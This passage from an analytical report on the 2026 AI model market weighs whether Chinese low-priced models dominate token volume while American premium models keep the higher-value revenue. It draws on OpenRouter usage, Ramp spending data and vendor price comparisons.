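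Thirty straight weeks in the lead support that view better than the March figures did, since no single launch or free offer lasted that long. But although users kept choosing cheap models, they switched vendors readily, and Moonshot lost this traffic within months of winning it. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash handled about a trillion tokens within a day of its release on September 10, and none of the three models OpenClaw users called most in March was in their top ten by December.

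The other view is that Chinese models do a large amount of low-priced work while American models keep the more lucrative work. Yicai Global concluded in November that Chinese vendors still had trouble turning their lead into revenue because foreign models remained highly competitive for high-value tasks.

Selland (2026), in *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, found that models costing under $1 per million input tokens handled roughly 80% of OpenRouter's volume, while those at $5 or more handled 3.3%. At 24 times the average price, the expensive group would bring in as much money as the cheap one. In April, Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026) put premium models' prices at 10 to 30 times those of cheaper models. Later in the year, Claude Opus 4.8's output price was 89 times that of DeepSeek V4 Flash, according to Sinolytics. The expensive models could therefore have brought in as much money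 as the cheap ones while handling far fewer tokens.

Data from outside OpenRouter also support this second view. YipitData's panel of large companies represents about $20 billion a year in cloud spending, nearly eight times the estimate for OpenRouter. Tunguz (2026) reports in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* that token use among customers of Ramp, an American corporate-spending platform, rose 11.1-fold while their spending rose 4.7-fold. Anthropic, which sells some of the most expensive models on the market, increased its sales 13.6-fold, according to its stock-market filing, though possibly over a different period.

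American vendors were under pressure too. Fortune (2026), also using Ramp's data, reported that the average price American businesses paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March to 68 cents by September. The most advanced models' share of use fell from about 53% to 45% in roughly a month. In August, the top 1% of spenders, who supply about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10%. If those customers keep moving routine work to cheaper models, American vendors will lose revenue, but Chinese vendors will receive only a small part of what the customers save.
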